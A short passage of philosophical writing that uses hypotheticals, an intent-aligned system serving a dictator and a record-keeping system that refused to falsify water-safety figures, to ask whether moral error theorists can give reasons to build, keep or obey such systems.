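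Even if a system receives only modest commands, somebody has to decide whether to build it, deploy it or obey it, and intent alignment alone is not a reason to do any of these. The dictator's opponents want to stop his system because it is intent-aligned. An engineer who says "I only build what the operator asks for" is either relying on a normative premise about operators or just describing her job.

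Error theorists can still give people reasons for such decisions. On Mackie's view, someone has a reason to do what would help satisfy his desires, and those desires are part of what makes it a reason. The people who drink from the river therefore have an excellent reason to keep the record-keeper that refused to lie. McPherson and Plunkett point out that some error theories go further and deny that any norm has real authority. Anyone who accepts such a theory still has to vote on the record-keeper's future, but can't claim that there is an authoritatively correct way to vote.

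A town councillor who accepts only the moral error theory can vote to keep the system because she wants safe water. The manager may prefer a system that falsifies the figures when he asks. If he doesn't care about the town or fear the law, she can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to want the honest one, though she can still outvote him.
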